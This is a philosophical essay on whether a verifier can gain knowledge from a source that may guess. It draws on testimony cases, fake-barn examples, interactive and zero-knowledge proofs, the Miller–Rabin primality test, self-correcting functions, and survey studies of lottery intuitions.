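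Lackey also imagines Bertha, whose brain surgery went wrong. When Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, but she lies about animals so consistently that she says "deer" anyway. She doesn't know that she saw a deer, but someone who takes her word for it can learn that she did, because she would hardly ever say "deer" unless she had seen one.

In all these cases the speaker lacks belief, but what she says still depends on the facts. If the fossil had shown something else, the teacher would have told the class something else. A guess doesn't depend on the facts in this way. Suppose the teacher loses her notes and tosses a coin to decide which of two species to name. If she happens to name the right one, her pupils believe something true, but they don't seem to know it.

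Fricker makes the same distinction in *Unreliable Testimony*. She points out that Lackey's speakers are reliable although they lack knowledge, so a speaker who is right only by chance is not one of them. The lucky speaker "has no goods to give". Lackey's examples therefore help the verifier if her source is a machine without beliefs, but not if it guessed.

### Learning from a guess

People may occasionally learn from a guess, if something other than the speaker protects them from error. In *Testimony, testimonial belief, and safety*, Charlie Pelling argues that a belief can be safe even when the testimony behind it is not. In his example, a farmer, Fred, hears a rustle in the bushes, assumes Randy made it, and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land." Fred is right, but only by luck, since an animal could easily have made the noise. Randy now believes that he is trespassing, and his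 belief is safe because he could hardly have heard that shout anywhere except on Fred's land.

In an example from Goldberg, Mary glances at a milk carton in Frank's fridge and tells her son that there is milk. Frank usually puts the carton back empty, so she could easily have been wrong, but he is in the room and would have corrected her. The verifier would be in the son's position if an expert were reading along with her and would have objected to a wrong answer.

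The verifier's own knowledge could also protect her from a wrong guess. Suppose question 301 has four options. The source can tell that the answer is A or B, but not which, and guesses A. If the verifier already knows that B is wrong, she would have rejected the answer had the source guessed B, so she can learn from the source that the answer is A. Graham and Bachman describe similar cases, in which the hearer's background knowledge makes up for what the speaker lacks.

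The 300 checks don't protect her in either way, because they concern other questions. She would have believed a wrong guess on question 301 as readily as a right one.

### When the source knew this answer but guesses elsewhere

Suppose the source answered question 301 from real ability but guesses on some other questions, like the source that knew 996 answers in 1,000. If a speaker's knowledge were always enough to give an unsuspicious hearer knowledge, these guesses wouldn't matter.

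Christopher Peacocke denies that a speaker's knowledge is always enough to give the listener knowledge. In his example, Mary sometimes looks outside to see whether it is raining and sometimes consults an astrological table with the curtains closed. Today she looks, sees rain and tells a friend on the telephone. Peacocke thinks the friend doesn't learn that it is raining. Graham agrees, because Mary could just as easily have relied on astrology and said the same thing when it was dry.

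Fricker takes the opposite view of a similar case. Cyril's wife, Maud, is having an affair. Whenever she comes home late she tells him that she was working, which is usually true. He has years of evidence of her honesty and can't tell when she is lying. Fricker thinks that when Maud really was working, Cyril learns this from her, although she could easily have been with her lover that night. Fricker compares him to someone who reaches the chemist in time and gets his medicine, but only by luck, because he didn't know it was open late that day.

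The comparison assumes that Cyril got knowledge and not just a true belief. The medicine is the same whether or not the shop was nearly closed, but Peacocke thinks knowledge may be different. Fricker herself allows that intuitions may shift if Maud is nearly always with her lover and tells the truth only this once, but still thinks that Cyril learns the truth.

### Barn façades

Epistemologists usually discuss near misses of this kind through an example about barns, which Carl Ginet invented and Goldman (1976) made famous in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry is driving through the countryside when he sees a barn and believes it is one. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road. Goldman thought that most of us, once told about the façades, would be strongly inclined to withdraw the claim that Henry knows he is seeing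 a barn. But Henry's eyes are working well and he is looking at a real barn, so he isn't much like the man who reads the time from a stopped clock.

Lackey has a version with testimony. Pierre, newly arrived in Chicago, asks Zoe, a passer-by, the way to the Sears Tower. She knows and tells him, but everyone else in that part of the city is dishonest or incompetent. Lackey and Graham think Pierre doesn't learn the way, while Fricker thinks he does.

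The verifier's tests largely protect her from Pierre's problem. Fricker argues that, if knowledge requires reliability, a hearer needs an "effective filter" that would stop her from believing any falsehood she might easily be told. A passer-by who guessed among four options would have about one chance in a million of passing even the first ten checks, so the verifier would have turned him away. But she filters sources rather than single answers, so once a source has passed, she believes its guesses as readily as its competent answers.

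This makes her position like Henry's only if the source could easily have guessed wrongly on question 301 itself. The façades threaten Henry's knowledge because the building on that site might have been one of them. Façades in a distant country would not threaten it.

The proportion of fakes matters too. Henry's district is full of them, whereas the source that knew 996 of 1,000 answers guessed only the other four. If Henry had driven past 249 real barns and one façade, it would be much less tempting to deny that he knew the real ones were barns.

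### Random lapses and weak subjects

Two sources can guess equally often and still differ in whether question 301 was at risk. Suppose each answers 10,000 four-option questions, guesses on 40 of them, gets 30 of those 40 wrong, and is right about everything else. Each has about a 40 per cent chance of passing 300 random checks. The *erratic* source guesses when it loses concentration, which happens at random moments. The *patchy* source guesses only on the 40 questions about medieval treaties. Question 301 is one of 2,000 about chemistry.

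The table shows what share of the answers would be wrong, on average, depending on how one groups them.

| Group of answers | Erratic source | Patchy source |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| The 2,000 about chemistry | 0.3% | 0% |
| The 40 about medieval treaties | 0.3% | 75% |
| Those the source did not guess | 0% | 0% |

The erratic source could have lapsed on question 301, so the case resembles the fake-barn case, except that the fakes are rare. Sorting the answers by subject doesn't help. Whether the verifier's belief is safe depends on whether safety tolerates a few errors in nearby situations. The patchy source was never at risk of guessing on question 301, so her belief about chemistry is safe unless we insist on grouping it with beliefs about treaties.

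Fricker discusses a mechanic who is reliable about cars but hopeless at driving directions, and a customer who would believe him about either. If we judge reliability across everything he might tell the customer, even the customer's true belief about the engine counts as unreliable. Fricker uses a broad grouping like this to argue that knowledge from testimony doesn't require reliability. But she admits that a narrower grouping would change the significance of her examples, and someone who wants to keep the requirement can group the mechanic's statements by topic. Some narrowing seems unavoidable anyway, since, as Fricker says, a person can reliably add small numbers even though she would go wrong with long sequences of very large ones.

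If the group is too narrow, the requirement is worthless, since even a lucky guess that 97 is prime counts as unsafe only if we group it with other guesses. The last row of the table has a similar problem. It groups only the answers that the source didn't guess, so both sources count as perfect merely because the guesses have been left out. Fricker calls a closely related way of describing methods "a cheap trick".

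Grouping by subject is more defensible because the verifier can see what question 301 is about before she believes the answer, but she can't see whether the source was concentrating. That difference also explains Dretske's case of a wine drinker. George can tell a Medoc from a Chianti by taste, but he thinks that both come from Bordeaux. After drinking a Medoc, he tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux. He knows this, but he would have said the same after a Chianti, and Dretske thinks that the friend can't learn it from him. George is wrong only about Chianti, but his friend can't tell from his report which wine he drank, as she could have if he had said "a Medoc".

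### Whether a near miss matters

Ernest Sosa's theory gives less weight to what could easily have happened. Kvanvig (2010) sets out its three central terms in *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*. A belief is *accurate* if it is true, *adroit* if it manifests a competence, and *apt* if it is true because of that competence. An archer's shot is apt if it hits the target because of her skill, even if a gust of wind could easily have spoiled it.

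Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge". In a footnote that *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology* quotes, he says that the people in Gettier's own examples lack even this, but that Henry arguably lacks only "reflective knowledge", which also requires an apt belief that the source of the first belief is reliable. So in one sense Henry knows that he is looking at a barn, but in a more demanding sense he doesn't.

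Applied to the verifier, this seems to give her animal knowledge if she competently picked out a good source and it answered question 301 competently. Her belief is then true because of their combined abilities, whatever the source does on other questions. If the source guessed correctly, she lacks animal knowledge, because neither its ability nor hers explains why the answer is right. It is harder to tell whether she has reflective knowledge. She has strong evidence that the source was not guessing, but if the source is erratic, she would have had the same evidence even if it had guessed.

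Duncan Pritchard disagrees about Henry. He accepts that Henry's belief is true mainly because of his ability to recognise barns, but thinks Henry still doesn't know, since he could easily have been looking at a façade. On Pritchard's view, knowledge requires safety as well as ability. Even a competent answer from an erratic source may therefore fail to give the verifier knowledge if the source could easily have lapsed.

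They could also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Recognising barns might be an ability to tell them from whatever else is around, in which case Henry loses it when he enters the district. Fricker similarly suggests that a driver can know she sees a barn if the façades are a freak event, but that a driver who grew up among façades she couldn't tell from barns would never have had the ability to recognise barns by sight. An erratic source's lapses are a permanent feature rather than a freak event, so Fricker's suggestion counts against the verifier. But lapses as rare as one in 250 hardly show that the source lacks the ability to answer questions about chemistry.

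The barn example may be too weak to decide between Sosa and Pritchard. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the ordinary concept of knowledge perhaps never consistently implied that Henry lacks knowledge. If they are right, Pritchard can't rely much on the claim that he lacks it. The argument against a source that guesses on question 301 doesn't depend on that claim, because Sosa and Pritchard both deny that the verifier knows in that case.

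### Sources that say when they don't know

The verifier would be much better off if the source left a question blank whenever it would otherwise have guessed. A lapse on question 301 would then have given her no answer instead of a wrong one, and the comparison with façades would no longer apply. Sosa describes a hunter who shoots well and judges well which shots to take. A source that abstains has something like this second skill, and its correct answers owe less to luck.

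Her random checks can provide evidence of this habit. If the source left 40 of the 10,000 questions blank, she would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one blank among her 300. She could also add questions that nobody can answer, such as what an invented treaty says about fishing rights. If the source declined all of 60 such questions, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 5 per cent on its rate of guessing on questions like these. That wouldn't show that it recognises the limits of its knowledge in chemistry, where a question just beyond its ability may look like one it can answer.

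A source can also give an answer and mark it as a guess. Suppose the erratic source marks 30 of its 40 guesses, chosen at random. The remaining ten will include seven or eight errors on average, so the error rate among the unmarked answers falls from 0.3 per cent to less than 0.08 per cent. The source could catch the other ten by marking more answers, but if it had to mark 1,000 to catch all 40 guesses, the verifier would lose 960 answers that the source knew. Marking also works only if the source can tell when it is guessing. Mary believes in astrology, so she wouldn't mark her astrological forecasts.

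The verifier should test the patchy source on the subject she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a supporting argument that it makes little sense to ask how reliable testimony is as a whole, because people's statements about their taste in music are much more reliable than their statements about politics. If she spreads 300 checks over the whole batch, only about 60 will be on chemistry. If those 60 answers are all correct, the 95 per cent limit on the error rate in chemistry is just under 5 per cent. If she uses all 300 checks on chemistry and again finds no errors, the limit falls to 0.9 per cent. She would then know less about the source's reliability on treaties, but she doesn't need that to judge question 301.

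Testing an erratic source on one subject doesn't expose its lapses any better than testing it on all of them. Asking question 301 again might expose a lapse there. If the source's lapses are independent and each guess is equally likely to be any of the four options, the probability that it gives the same wrong answer twice is about 3 in a million. This check fails if the source remembers its first guess and repeats it.

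## Tests aimed at the claim itself

The verifier's 300 checks gave her evidence about the source, but none concerned question 301. Some claims allow a challenge test, in which she asks random questions that the source can answer reliably only if the claim is true. This test works even if the source has no record.

### Two balls

Suppose the verifier is colour-blind. She has two balls that look exactly alike to her, and a source tells her that they differ in colour. Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, uses this puzzle, with one red ball and one green, to introduce a topic in cryptography. The verifier could find out how often the source is right about the colours of other things. But she can also test its claim about these two balls:

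1. She shows the source one ball in each hand.
2. Out of its sight, she tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, she swaps the balls, and if it lands tails, she leaves them where they are.
3. She shows the balls again, and the source has to say whether she swapped them.

If the balls differ in colour and the source can see the difference, it will be right every time. If they are identical, it sees exactly the same thing whether or not she swapped them. Its answer then can't depend on how the coin landed, so it has a one in two chance of being right, whatever it does. The chance that it is right in all of 20 rounds is

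(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576.

The test shows only that the source can tell the balls apart. If one had a scratch she had missed, the source could pass even though both were red. To conclude anything about colour, she also has to know that the balls are alike in every other way, as they are in Wang's example.

### Interactive proofs

The ball test is a simple interactive proof, an idea that the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, explains that they added two ingredients to the ordinary idea of a written proof: the verifier makes random choices, and she exchanges messages with a prover. She needs only modest computing power, while the prover may have any amount. The exchange has to meet two conditions:

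- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, a prover who follows the rules convinces the verifier with high probability.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover, whatever it does, has more than a low probability of convincing her.

The *soundness error* is the highest probability with which a prover can pass when the claim is false. In the ball test, it is 1/2 after one round and 1 in 1,048,576 after 20, if the verifier rejects the claim after a single mistake. Vadhan's definition requires only that she accept true claims at least two times in three and false ones at most one time in three. These thresholds are arbitrary because she can repeat the exchange and go by the majority of results.

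Vadhan's first example has the same structure as the ball test. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph the shuffled one came from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the claim is true, but if it is false, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either and the prover can only guess.

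Vadhan reports a theorem that interactive proofs cover every kind of mathematical claim that a computer can settle using memory that grows only polynomially with the claim's length, however long the computation takes. Computer scientists believe that many of these claims have no short written proof.

After 20 rounds with the balls, the verifier still doesn't know which one is red. The source only told her whether she had swapped them, which she already knew. An interactive proof is *zero-knowledge* if, when the claim is true, the verifier could have produced everything she sees during the exchange without the source. This makes it hard for her to convince others. A film of the 20 rounds wouldn't convince a sceptical friend, since she and the source could have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

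*Challenging epistemology* (Bledin 2008) asks what philosophers can learn from such proofs. Its example is a cat who wants to convince a mouse that a path connects the north and south entrances of a maze, but doesn't want to show him the path. The cat puts the mouse down at a random spot, the mouse picks an entrance at random, and the cat has to lead him there. If no path connects the entrances, every spot is cut off from at least one of them, so the cat will fail at least half the time. If there is a path, the mouse becomes convinced of it after enough rounds, but he has seen only walks that he could have taken alone.

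Bledin concludes that these exchanges are not mathematical proofs. Some people take them to show that theories of mathematical knowledge must allow for interaction or probabilistic evidence, or that a proof is just whatever persuades. Bledin considers these lessons either old or misleading. The use of interaction is certainly old, since lawyers have cross-examined witnesses for centuries. But unlike these exchanges, cross-examination doesn't usually come with a limit on how often a liar can get through it.

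### From the soundness error to the probability of the claim

After 20 correct answers, it is tempting to say that there is only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance that the balls are identical. But that figure is the probability that the source passes if the balls are identical. The verifier wants to know the probability that they are identical, given that it passed. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(identical | pass) = s(1 − q) ÷ [s(1 − q) + cq]

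Here q is her probability before the test that the balls are different, c is the probability that the source passes if they are different, and s is the probability that it passes if they are identical. The table assumes that c is 1 and that s is as high as soundness allows.

| Probability beforehand that the balls differ | Probability that they are identical after 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
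| 1 in 2 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,050 | about 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 1 in a million | 49% | about 1 in 1.1 million |

In the last row, the balls might come from a factory where only one pair in a million differs in colour. If the verifier tested a million pairs, the source would pass on the one pair that differs and, by luck, on about one identical pair. A pass would therefore leave her with roughly even odds that the balls differ, even though the soundness error is less than one in a million.

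She can easily fix this by running more rounds. Every ten rounds without a mistake multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 1,024, so even a very sceptical verifier is soon convinced. A track record raises confidence much more slowly. Under Laplace's rule, she would need to check about a million other answers, and find no errors, to reduce the chance of an error in the next one to one in a million.

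### What the verifier has to trust

The tester doesn't have to trust the source. Soundness covers every strategy a source could follow, including guessing, lying, and answering 9,999 other questions correctly to deceive her about this one. She uses the source's answers as measurements rather than taking its word, so she doesn't need the evidence about a speaker that reductionists ask for.

She does have to trust herself and her surroundings. If her coin is heavily biased, if she loses track of which ball is which, or if there is a mirror behind her, the calculation fails. Some tests also require an assumption about the source. Vadhan distinguishes interactive proofs from *interactive arguments*, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power, so a verifier who accepts such an argument has to assume that the source can't do certain calculations in the time available.

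In the ball test, her own procedure makes her belief sensitive, whereas her belief about the soluble compound was sensitive only because the source was good at chemistry. If the balls had been identical, the source would have had a 97 per cent chance of making a mistake within the first five rounds, and a mistake would have led her to reject its claim.

This matters for an erratic source, which could easily have lapsed on question 301 without her noticing. If it lapses during the ball test, it will probably give a wrong answer, and she will reject a true claim. She then misses some knowledge but doesn't form a false belief.

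### Passing by luck when the claim is true

The source may still have guessed. Suppose the balls do differ, but the source is colour-blind too, guesses in every round and happens to be right all 20 times. The verifier now has a true belief and excellent evidence for it, but she seems no closer to knowledge than the man who read the right time from a stopped clock. A challenge test therefore doesn't eliminate the problem of lucky guesses, but it makes the problem a million times rarer than it would be if she believed every source that made such a claim.

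The usual soundness condition doesn't cover this case either, because it limits only how often a source can pass when the claim is false. Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021), in *A logic of interactive proofs*, state a condition that does. They use the following notation:

- t:_P α means that the prover has evidence t for the claim α.
- □_P α means that the prover knows that α.
- f:_V □_P α means that the exchange f gives the verifier a justification for holding that the prover knows that α.

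For claims that have an interactive proof, the logic contains these two principles, where n measures how demanding the exchange is (the number of rounds, for example):

If t:_P α, then the probability of f:_V □_P α is at least 1 − 1/n^k.

If not t:_P α, then the probability of f:_V □_P α is at most 1/n^k.

Both principles hold for every k, once n is large enough. In the ball test, a guesser passes n rounds with probability 1/2^n, which is below 1/n^4 when n is greater than 16. The second principle applies whenever the prover lacks the evidence t, even if the claim is true, so it covers the colour-blind source that guesses.

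This logic treats knowledge as factive in the ordinary sense and doesn't use the weaker intuitionistic formula of Artemov and Protopopescu. Justifications are factive too. If an exchange justifies the verifier in holding that the prover knows that α, then the prover does know it, and so α is true. A verifier fooled by a lucky guesser therefore has no justification in this sense, even though the exchange looked the same to her as a genuine one.

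The logic thus precisely describes someone who knows something through a challenge test, but it doesn't show that anyone can know things this way. One of its axioms is that whoever has a justification for something knows it, so a philosopher who thinks that a small chance of error rules out knowledge will deny that a successful exchange gives the verifier such a justification. Lehnherr and colleagues add that the verifier in a zero-knowledge exchange is very unlikely to learn what the prover's evidence is, even though she can know that the prover has knowledge.

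### Testing whether a number is prime

Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions through a test that needs no prover. Suppose a source says that some large number n is prime. The Miller–Rabin primality test, which Michael Rabin published in 1980 on the basis of earlier work by Gary Miller, lets the verifier examine the claim herself. It works as follows for an odd number n greater than 1:

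1. Divide n − 1 by 2 until the result, d, is odd.
2. Pick a random number b from 1 to n − 1 and find the remainder when b^d is divided by n.
3. Keep squaring this remainder, dividing by n each time, until the exponent reaches (n − 1)/2.
4. If the first remainder is 1, or if any remainder in the series is n − 1, then b is no evidence against n. Otherwise b is a *witness*, which proves that n is not prime.

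For example, 91 looks prime but is 7 × 13. Since 90 is 2 × 45, she needs only the remainder when b^45 is divided by 91. If b is 2, the remainder is 57, so 2 is a witness. If b is 9, the remainder is 1, so 9 is not a witness. Of the 90 numbers she could pick, 72 are witnesses.

A prime number has no witnesses, but Rabin proved that if n is not prime, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses. So if she picks k numbers at random for such an n, the chance that she misses every witness is at most 4^−k. Ten picks give a soundness error of at most 1 in 1,048,576, the same as 20 rounds with the balls.

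It makes no difference here if the source was guessing. Once the source has suggested n, the verifier tests whether n is prime. A lucky guess doesn't undermine the knowledge gained from that test, just as someone who happens to dig in the right place can still know what they found.

The figure 4^−k has the same limitation as the soundness error in the ball test. It is an upper limit on the probability that the test declares n prime when n is composite (that is, not prime). Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, mistakenly calls it a limit on the probability that the test is wrong when it declares n prime. Only about one in 345 odd numbers with 300 digits is prime. If the verifier picks one at random and it survives a single round, Rabin's theorem allows the chance that it is composite to be as high as 99 per cent, whereas Hamami's reading would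 put the limit at 25 per cent. After ten rounds the limit is about 1 in 3,000, compared with about one in a million on Hamami's reading. The real chance of error is much smaller, because most large composite numbers fail the test far more often than the theorem guarantees, but showing this takes further mathematics.

In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) correctly calculates that the number of rounds needed to convince someone grows only with the logarithm of her initial odds against the claim, so even a very doubtful person can convince herself quickly.

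### Truths that could not have been otherwise

A prime number could not have been composite, whereas two balls of different colours could have been the same colour. This makes it harder to say what is good about the primality test, since even a lucky guess that 97 is prime counts as safe. The relevant condition is therefore global safety, which requires that the same method could not easily have led her to *any* false belief.

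For the primality test, the answer depends on whether one considers only the number tested or also other numbers the verifier could easily have tested. If n is prime, the test cannot go wrong on n, whatever random numbers are picked, but it can go wrong on other numbers. If the verifier could just as easily have tested 91, she would have had a one in five chance of calling it prime with a single pick, and about a one in 95 trillion chance with 20 picks. The chance with 20 picks is low enough if safety requires her to avoid error in most nearby situations. If safety requires her to avoid error in all of them, the possibility of unlucky picks is enough to make her belief unsafe, just as the possibility of a different draw is for a lottery ticket holder.

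Sensitivity has a related difficulty, because nobody can say what arithmetic would have been like if a prime number had been composite. That makes it hard to assess the natural claim that the verifier would probably have found a witness if n had been composite. Easwaran avoids this difficulty by using conditional probabilities. Before the test, the verifier is certain that n will pass if it is prime, and she gives it a probability of at most 4^−k of passing if it is composite.

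This requires her to be uncertain about mathematics, which standard probability theory doesn't allow. Whether n is prime follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of the axioms ought to be certain of the answer. Easwaran replies that a person who was rational in this sense couldn't do mathematics, because she would already know all the theorems. He describes two ways to allow for this uncertainty. Daniel Garber would treat "n is prime" as a single unanalysed sentence, so that the calculation leaves out its connection with the axioms. Haim Gaifman would assign probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, such as those short enough for her to grasp. Easwaran thinks neither proposal is the final answer.

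### Whether mathematicians should accept such evidence

Mathematicians are willing to encrypt messages with numbers that have passed the Miller–Rabin test, but they won't say they have established that such a number is prime. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, quotes the computer scientist David Harel, who was content with very probable answers for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival" but not for mathematical truth. Fallis looks for a goal related to truth or knowledge that would explain this refusal, but finds no satisfactory one.

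Ordinary proofs contain errors too, so avoiding error is not a clear reason to prefer them to probabilistic tests. It took mathematicians eleven years to find the mistake in Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Fallis argues that the Miller–Rabin test can be more reliable than trial division, which proves that a number is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root. Trial division takes many more calculations, so there are more chances to make a mistake.

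Counting the slips needed to make a composite number look prime gives a better argument for the same conclusion than counting calculations, since most slips in trial division wouldn't have that effect. If n is the product of two different primes, only one division in the series can reveal this, and a single slip there is enough to hide it. Twenty random picks would include about 15 witnesses or more, and slips would have to hide all of them.

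Fallis also considers whether mathematicians might particularly want to avoid being wrong through bad luck. That would explain why they reject the test, since someone can carry it out perfectly and still miss all the witnesses. But he can't see why this kind of error should matter more than others if the test makes fewer errors overall. Anyone who accepts the usual verdicts on the newspaper reader and the ticket holder already treats errors due to chance differently. Fallis would presumably ask why such errors should matter more in those cases too.

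Easwaran accepts all of this for the sake of argument, but finds that probabilistic proofs, unlike ordinary ones, are not *transferable*. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Suppose someone publishes that 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17 all fail to show that 91 is composite. Readers can check that these numbers fail, and five random numbers would all fail only about once in 3,000 attempts. But the author may have chosen these five because they fail. The evidence is good only if the author chose them at random, and readers have to take the author's word for that.

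Using an agreed list of numbers, such as successive digits of π, wouldn't always solve the problem, because an author who only needed to show that some member of a large set was prime could search the set for a composite number that passed the test with that list.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers don't need the author's random numbers, because they can pick their own. An author can write that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime and that anyone can confirm this by running the test until they are satisfied. Jackson thinks it would beg the question to insist that readers use only deduction. He adds that ordinary proofs also leave gaps, which readers may fill in differently. For example, two mathematicians who read that 3/10 is less than 4/13 may check this with different calculations.

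Easwaran had anticipated the suggestion that readers could repeat the test. He says they would then be gathering new evidence, as a scientist does when repeating an experiment, rather than following the author's argument. He grants that the natural sciences do very well on such evidence, and leaves open whether mathematicians should also accept it.

This dispute hardly affects the verifier, since she picked the random numbers herself. Easwaran himself says that the lack of transferability matters to a person only as a member of a community, not when she is deciding what to believe. The lack of transferability may be a good reason for a journal to reject her evidence, and it explains why a film of the ball test is worthless to her friend, but it gives no reason to deny that she knows the claim is true.

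### The lottery again

Her position could still resemble that of someone who believes, from the odds alone, that their lottery ticket has lost. Easwaran thinks the two cases differ in an important way, because the result of the primality test, unlike the odds, depends on whether the belief is true. He says this puts her in a better position than the ticket holder, but he doesn't say it is enough for knowledge.

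Hamami argues that the test isn't enough for the verifier to know that n is prime. Suppose it were. She also knows that a prime number has no witnesses. If closure holds, so that she knows whatever she deduces from what she knows, then she can know of any number below n that it isn't a witness. But this is like knowing that a ticket will lose in a lottery where each ticket is a number below n and only witnesses win. Since most epistemologists deny that anyone can know from probabilities that a ticket will lose, Hamami concludes that the verifier knows only that n is very probably prime.

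Hamami compares her to someone with an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. Twenty times, this person draws a ball and puts it back, and every ball drawn is white. Hamami expects us to deny that this person knows the next ball won't be black.

It isn't obvious that we should treat someone drawing balls from the urn like a lottery ticket holder. If the urn contained any black balls, they would be the great majority, and she would almost certainly have drawn one by now. A ticket holder has made no comparable observation. Someone who agrees with Timothy Williamson that repeated draws can give knowledge of what an urn contains can accept Hamami's deduction and conclude that the verifier knows, for each number, that it isn't a witness.

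Hamami has two further reasons for comparing the test to a lottery. One is that the verifier knows in advance that the test will sometimes go wrong, and that this knowledge counts as evidence against its result. But newspaper readers also know that newspapers sometimes contain misprints, and hardly anyone thinks this stops them from learning the lottery results from a newspaper.

The other reason is that the test provides no normic support. If n turned out to be composite, the verifier's chance selection of the wrong numbers would fully explain why it had passed the test. Hamami suggests that this is why she doesn't know that n is prime.

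The same reasoning would imply that she doesn't know the balls differ in the ball test. If the balls were identical, the source would have made 20 lucky guesses, each as normal as a coin landing heads. The same would be true after 2,000 rounds. But an error by a competent chemist on question 301 might well be abnormal. So someone who thinks knowledge requires normic support could say that the verifier knows answer 301, which she never tested, but doesn't know that the balls differ, which she tested directly and has much stronger evidence for.

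A defender of normic support might reply that 20 correct guesses in a row would call for an explanation, since anyone would suspect a trick. But once the verifier has ruled out tricks, a run of lucky guesses has no explanation except luck. The defender could also accept that the verifier lacks knowledge and point out that the ticket holder lacks it too, however probable his belief is. But the ticket holder's odds don't depend on whether his ticket won, whereas the source's answers in the ball test depend on whether the balls differ. It seems more reasonable to conclude that normic support isn't necessary for knowledge.

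### Correcting a source with its own answers

Around 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed self-correction, a method that lies between testing the source and testing the claim. It applies to functions with the right kind of structure.

The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Suppose the verifier wants to know the value f(x), and the source is wrong about f on 1 per cent of inputs. The source may be wrong about x itself, so she doesn't ask about x directly. She picks a random input r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

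f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

Since r is equally likely to be any input, so is x + r. The source therefore has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about r, the same chance of being wrong about x + r, and at most a 2 per cent chance of being wrong about at least one of them. If it is right about both, the subtraction gives the right answer.

For example, let f(x) be the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, for x from 0 to 100, with all arithmetic done in remainders. Suppose the source is right about every input except 20, where it gives 50 instead of 39. If the verifier wants f(20) and picks r = 33, she asks for f(53), which is 68, and f(33), which is 29. The difference is 39, the correct value. She gets a wrong result only if she picks 0 or 20, a 2 in 101 chance.

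She can do better by making three trials with fresh random numbers and taking the answer that at least two of them agree on. This fails only if at least two of the trials fail, and the probability of that is at most

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 per cent. With five trials, it is less than 0.01 per cent. The calculation assumes that the source is fixed, so that its answer to each question doesn't depend on what else she asks. A source that changed its answers during the trials could mislead her.

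A source with an error rate of 1 per cent could still be wrong about every input the verifier cares about, if those inputs make up no more than 1 per cent of the total. Random checks alone could not solve this problem, but self-correction with three trials gives the right answer at least 99.88 per cent of the time for every input. It also no longer matters whether the source would have guessed at f(x), because the verifier hardly ever uses the source's answer for x.

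But she needs to know the source's error rate, and to find it she usually needs some correct values to compare with the source's answers. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to check the source against itself, by picking random inputs a and b and testing whether its answers satisfy f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). A source that nearly always passes must be close to some linear function, but it may be the wrong one. For example, a source that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would pass every time.

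She also has to know that the function is linear, because linearity makes the source's answers about other inputs evidence about f(20) in particular, and not just about the source's reliability. Facts about chemistry are rarely related so simply. Nobody can find out whether one compound dissolves in water by subtracting the answers about two others, so self-correction won't help the verifier with question 301, and she would do better to test the compound in water.

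## How people judge such cases in experiments

Hamami's comparison of a primality test to a lottery works only if a ticket holder can't know from the odds that his ticket will lose. Philosophers who deny that he can know this usually assume that other people would agree. John Hawthorne takes it as given that people are generally inclined to deny such knowledge, and cites the New York State lottery's slogan, "Hey, you never know". Turri and Friedman (2013) noticed that nobody had tested the assumption, so they tested it by asking people in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*.

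### Odds and news reports

First, 45 people in the United States read a story in which a shop assistant offers Lois a lottery ticket. She replies that she isn't going to buy a losing ticket, and she is right that the ticket is a loser. When asked whether Lois "knows" or "only believes" this, 91 per cent chose "only believes". Yet 80 per cent thought she was justified in believing it, so most of those who denied that she knew had a reason other than finding her belief unreasonable.

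In a second experiment, 143 people each read one of three versions of a story about Ellen, who correctly concludes that her lottery ticket has lost. In one, Ellen misses the news and relies on the odds, which are ten million to one against her. In another, she hears a newscaster announce a different winning number. In the third, she hears the announcement, remembers that a newscaster has only a one-in-ten-million chance of misreporting the number, and draws her conclusion from that.

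| What Ellen relies on | Said she knows | Said there was some chance that her ticket had won |
|---|---|---|
| The odds of winning | 20% | 88% |
| The news and its error rate | 66% | 90% |
| The news alone | 80% | 39% |

Most people therefore share both usual verdicts, that a ticket holder who knows only the odds doesn't know her ticket lost and that someone who hears the result does. They don't seem to be infallibilists. Among those who granted that Ellen's ticket might have won, 63 per cent in each news group still said she knew it had lost, compared with 14 per cent in the group who read about the odds.

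Longer odds don't seem to make people more willing to say that a ticket holder knows he has lost. In the second of two surveys by Ebert and colleagues, with 168 usable participants, 14 per cent said that a man knew he had lost a raffle when his chance of winning was one in 10,000. When the chance was one in 10^80, 17 per cent said so, which is not a statistically significant difference. The share who thought his belief was justified did rise, from 82 to 97 per cent. Two of the three researchers had expected extreme odds to affect judgments about knowledge too, because their students had changed their minds in class. They now think they unintentionally influenced the students.

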